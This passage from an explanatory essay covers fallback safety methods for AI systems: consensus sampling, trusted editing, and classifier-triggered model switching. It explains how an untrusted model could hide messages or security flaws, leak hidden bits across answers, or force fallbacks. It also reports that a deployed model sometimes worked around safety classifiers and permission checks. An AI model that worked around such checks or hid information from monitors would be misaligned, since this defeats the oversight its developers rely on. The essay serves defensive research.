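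If the predicted probability that the administrator deletes the records is 0.001, an AI limited by that prediction can always delete them and add only log(1/0.001), or about 6.9, to the divergence. A large enough reward outweighs that penalty, however much harm the deletion does. The penalty would be infinite if the AI were limited by the administrator's real behaviour, because the administrator never deletes the records.

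The language models of 2024 were too weak to show the predicted failure exactly, but Cohen and colleagues trained one with reinforcement learning and found evidence that the result matters in practice. They propose a theoretical alternative, which replaces the rule "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do". In the example, the administrator might well not delete the records, so the new rule forbids deleting them. This rule could be very restrictive in unfamiliar situations, where it is hard to be sure a trusted person would take any particular action.

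### Requiring agreement

Consensus sampling also limits outputs to what trusted models might produce, but it can decline to answer. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, designed it for a group of k models of which at least s are safe, when nobody knows which ones. The system does the following:

1. It picks one of the k models at random and draws an output from it.
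2. It calculates the probability that each model gives to that output.
3. It accepts the output with a probability equal to the average of the s smallest of these figures divided by the average of all k.
4. If it rejects the output, it starts again. After N rejections, it *abstains*, meaning that it gives no answer.

The risk of a harmful answer is at most N times the average risk of the s safest models. In each round, the chance of drawing a given output is the average of its probabilities under all k models. Multiplying by the acceptance probability cancels that average and leaves the average of the s smallest probabilities, which can't exceed the average over the s safest models. Adding this up over all harmful outputs and N rounds gives the bound. The argument works for any set of outputs, so nobody has to define harm in advance.

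With one trusted and one untrusted model (k = 2 and s = 1), the chance of accepting an action in a given round is the smaller of the two models' probabilities. In the running example, that is 0.001 for the harmful action and 0.1 for the harmless one:

| Rounds (N) | Harmful action | Harmless action | No answer | Guaranteed limit on harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10% | 10.0% | 89.9% | 0.1% |
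| 5 | 0.41% | 40.9% | 58.7% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 0.65% | 64.9% | 34.5% | 1% |
| 50 | 0.99% | 98.5% | 0.5% | 5% |

If the fallback takes over whenever the system abstains, the system becomes a hard switch triggered by disagreement. The guarantee holds even if the untrusted model gives the harmless action a probability of zero, a case where the geometric mixture failed. But the system then almost never answers, so a hostile model can still force the fallback to take over.

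*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) describes a variant that abstains less often. It keeps rejected outputs, and if no output has passed after the last round, it flips a coin to decide whether to abstain or return one of the rejected outputs that came closest to passing. With ten rounds, this halves the abstentions in the example and adds only about 0.02 percentage points of harm, since at least one of the ten candidates is almost always harmless.

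If the untrusted model gives harmless actions no probability, however, the harmful action comes closest to passing, and the variant executes it about half the time. Adding a second trusted model would prevent this, because harmless actions would score much higher than harmful ones.

### How much models overlap

Consensus sampling gives useful answers only if the safe models often assign similar probabilities to the same outputs. Kalai and colleagues measure this *overlap* by taking the lowest probability that any safe model gives to each output and adding these up. If two of three models are safe and their overlap is at least 0.2, the chance of abstaining after N rounds is at most 0.9^N, or about 35% after ten rounds.

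Two good language models may overlap very little. Even if they differ only in punctuation, the differences can add up and shrink the overlap exponentially with the length of the text. Short, tightly specified outputs are more promising. For a yes-or-no decision, overlap is the same as agreement, so the method may suit an agent deciding whether to approve a payment better than one writing a program.

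The main reason to accept so many abstentions is that some harms cannot be detected in the finished output. A model can hide a message in an ordinary-looking picture or plant a security flaw in a program, and Kalai and colleagues cite proofs that inspection cannot reliably reveal either. Comparing probabilities can still reveal the message, because the model that hid it assigns that exact picture a much higher probability than an honest model would.

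A test of consensus sampling used 30 image descriptions and three sources, one of which hid a made-up 20-digit credit card number in its pictures. Choosing a source at random returns a picture with a hidden number a third of the time. Consensus sampling returned none in 30 attempts at any setting, and its abstention rate fell from 37% with one round to zero with four.

Kalai and colleagues call the test a sanity check. The test was easy because the dishonest source stood out by giving its own picture a probability of 1, and the two honest sources overlapped completely because they were the same model. With only 30 attempts, the true failure rate could be as high as 12%.

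The guarantee covers one answer at a time. Each answer can leak up to log₂(N + 1) bits of hidden information, which is one bit when N = 1. A 67-bit card number could therefore leak over 67 answers. Kalai and colleagues leave open how to extend the method to agents that act repeatedly.

Models may also fail together. An attacker would have to plant a hidden trigger in more than k − s of the models, but some *jailbreaks* (prompts that get round a model's safety training) work on many models at once. Consensus sampling gives little protection against those, because the models would give the same harmful answer.

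### Letting the trusted model edit

In *trusted editing*, the untrusted model writes a draft and the trusted model revises it before anyone uses it. This is the closest equivalent of the smallest safe correction. If a draft program archives old files correctly but also deletes the backups, the trusted model can remove the deletion and keep the rest. Unlike a geometric mixture, editing can preserve a good idea that the trusted model would never have produced, as long as the trusted model can recognise that it is good.

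There is no agreed way to measure how small a change to a program is, because changing one character can reverse what the program does. A larger problem is that the editor can correct only the flaws it detects. A drone's filter uses equations to calculate which actions are safe, but an editor has to judge whether unfamiliar code is safe and may be less capable than the model that wrote the code.

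A thorough rewrite might remove some harms that the editor cannot see. Kalai and colleagues report that paraphrasing often destroys hidden messages, but that messages hidden with newer techniques survive it and some cannot be removed without changing the meaning of the text. The more the editor rewrites, the more the result depends on the editor's ability and the less the untrusted model contributes. Experiments in AI control, the study of how to use AI models safely even if they work against their developers, have generally found that supervision by a trusted model makes harm less likely but also reduces usefulness.

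Kalai and colleagues also suggest reversing the roles. A small model that is unlikely to hide anything would write the answer. Larger, untrusted models would give it short hints beforehand and judge afterwards whether the answer was valid. They would influence the text only through the hints and that judgment, which limits what they can hide in it. However, this works only for tasks that the small model can complete with help.

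### Routing flagged requests to another model

Hard switching doesn't require combining texts, and AI companies already use it. In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with *classifiers*, separate AI systems that look for signs of misuse. They cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers). When a classifier flagged a request, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered it instead, and the user saw a notice.

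Anthropic has since used different fallbacks for different subjects. The table combines two Anthropic help pages, *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* and *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*. It also includes OpenAI's rule for customers who connect their own software to its models, from *Cybersecurity checks*.

| System | What sets off the alarm | What happens |
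|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 | Offensive cybersecurity | Opus 4.8 answers |
| Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 | Biology with both helpful and harmful uses | Opus 5 answers |
| Claude Opus 5 | Offensive cybersecurity | Opus 4.8 answers |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Offensive cybersecurity | Opus 4.8 answers |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Biology with both uses; some work on building advanced language models | Opus 5 answers |
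| Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 | Attempts to extract the model's reasoning | Anthropic blocks the request |
| OpenAI's cybersecurity models | Suspicious activity above a threshold | OpenAI may limit access during a review |

Anthropic's classifiers check the user's message, files, search results and anything else the model reads, so any of these can raise the alarm. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that, for Opus 5, a probe examines the model's internal activity on every request, and a second model judges only the exchanges the probe flags. This saves computing time, but the second model cannot catch a danger the probe misses.

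After a switch, the conversation stays with the weaker model until the user switches back, so the switch is latched. The original request is still in the conversation at that point and may set off the alarm again, which resembles chattering. Anthropic recommends editing the earlier message before switching back.

### False alarms

Neither company's pages give a false-alarm rate. Anthropic reported at launch that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions, but that figure includes correct alarms. OpenAI expects its checks to affect "only a small portion of traffic" and says they may occasionally flag legitimate security work. It gives "find vulnerabilities in my code" as an example of an ambiguous request, which could come from someone repairing a program or planning to attack it.

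Test results give some idea of how often the classifiers flag questions in the affected subjects. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports the testing company Vals AI's results on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Fable 5 scored 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the questions that Fable 5 refused, and 55.56% when each refusal counted as a failure. The classifiers must therefore have flagged at least 37.6% of the questions, although these were exam questions. Across all of Vals AI's tests, counting refusals as failures lowered the score only from 75.14% to 74.92%, so the rate can be very high in one subject even when the effect on the average is small.

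Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to flag some requests that are probably harmless, and calls this a safety margin (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). This follows the same logic as the threshold C/(C + H), which is low when a missed danger is far worse than a needless switch. After researchers at Amazon found a way around the safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks their technique in over 99% of cases but flags more harmless coding requests.

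A better monitor can recover some of the loss. In August, *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a retrained classifier that reduced biology-related switches by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. If the new classifier catches every dangerous request that the old one caught, at least that share of the earlier switches in those tests was unnecessary. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, published in September, reports that the model has fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch, but that its safeguards still trigger more often than those of Opus 5.

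### A hidden reduction in ability

Anthropic first tried a softer method for requests about building advanced language models, and it is the closest thing to a partial handover among deployed systems. According to the original Fable 5 system card, quoted in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Ready, 2026), the same model would keep answering, but Anthropic would make it less effective by changing the prompt, adjusting its internal activity or using a slightly retrained version, without users knowing.

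Ready objected that a developer who received a bad answer could not tell whether the model was confused, the problem was unsolvable or the safeguard had activated. Within days, Anthropic apologised and replaced the method with a visible switch to Opus 4.8. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that people can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so it has to be robust, while a hidden one can be narrower and cause fewer false alarms.

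The episode shows an advantage of hard switching: when the switch is labelled, users know which model is responsible for an answer and can look for help elsewhere. Readers can't otherwise see that an answer is worse than it might have been. A drone pilot would hardly notice this advantage, because a pilot can feel a blend taking effect.

These systems are weaker evidence about an AI that is itself hostile. Anthropic's classifiers mainly guard against dangerous users, and Anthropic chose Opus 5 as the biology fallback because it is less capable of helping a malicious user. A Simplex fallback is instead safer because engineers have verified it. Opus 4.8 could also find the same software vulnerabilities that Amazon reported Fable 5 finding, so switching to Opus 4.8 does not remove every ability that the alarm concerns.

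### What physical control has and text lacks

The Simplex safety argument starts with a model that predicts an action's consequences, such as the equations for a car's motion. No comparable equations predict what will happen after an agent sends an email or changes a program that thousands of other programs use, because the result depends on people's reactions and on computers that the monitor cannot inspect. A classifier can estimate whether an action resembles harmful ones, but it does not calculate the action's consequences.

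Without such a model, engineers cannot calculate a recoverable region, but they can sometimes create a small one. If a database keeps every change provisional until someone confirms it, the fallback can cancel unconfirmed changes and restore the original data. But this covers only the database. If the agent has already emailed a customer's records to the wrong person, the fallback cannot undo the disclosure.

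Harm can also build up across steps that are harmless separately. An agent may have good reason to read a confidential file and good reason to send an email, but no good reason to put the file's contents in the email. A car's monitor can ignore the car's past if it knows the current position and speed, but an agent's monitor may need the whole history of what the agent has read and done. Even with that history, the monitor may not be able to tell what the agent intends to do next.

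A fallback that can finish or undo a half-done task is still missing. When a classifier flags a question before the model has answered, the weaker model can start again, but an agent may already have changed hundreds of files by the time it is flagged. Anthropic's automatic switching also applies in Claude Code, its programming tool, where the weaker model takes over the same conversation and any work the first model left unfinished.

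Anthropic cites a report from the payments company Stripe that Fable 5 took one day to make a change across 50 million lines of code, which would have taken a team more than two months by hand. If an alarm stopped such a change halfway, some parts of the program might follow the new design and others the old one, leaving the program broken. Fable 5's lead over Anthropic's other models is largest on long, complex tasks, so the fallback may be least able to finish the work when the most work is left. For a task like this, engineers could save a copy of the code before the agent starts and keep the changed version out of use until it is finished and checked. The fallback would then only have to restore the copy, which a simple program can do.

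The trusted parts also have to stay out of the agent's reach, which is harder when the agent's job is to operate computers. Anthropic monitored its staff's use of Mythos 5.1, the version of Fable 5.1 with fewer safeguards, and found that the model sometimes worked around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks. Anthropic reports that this happened in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs and that the model was trying to complete the user's task. Running the monitor on a separate computer, with permissions the agent cannot change, would provide some of the isolation that Nesti and colleagues built for their rover.
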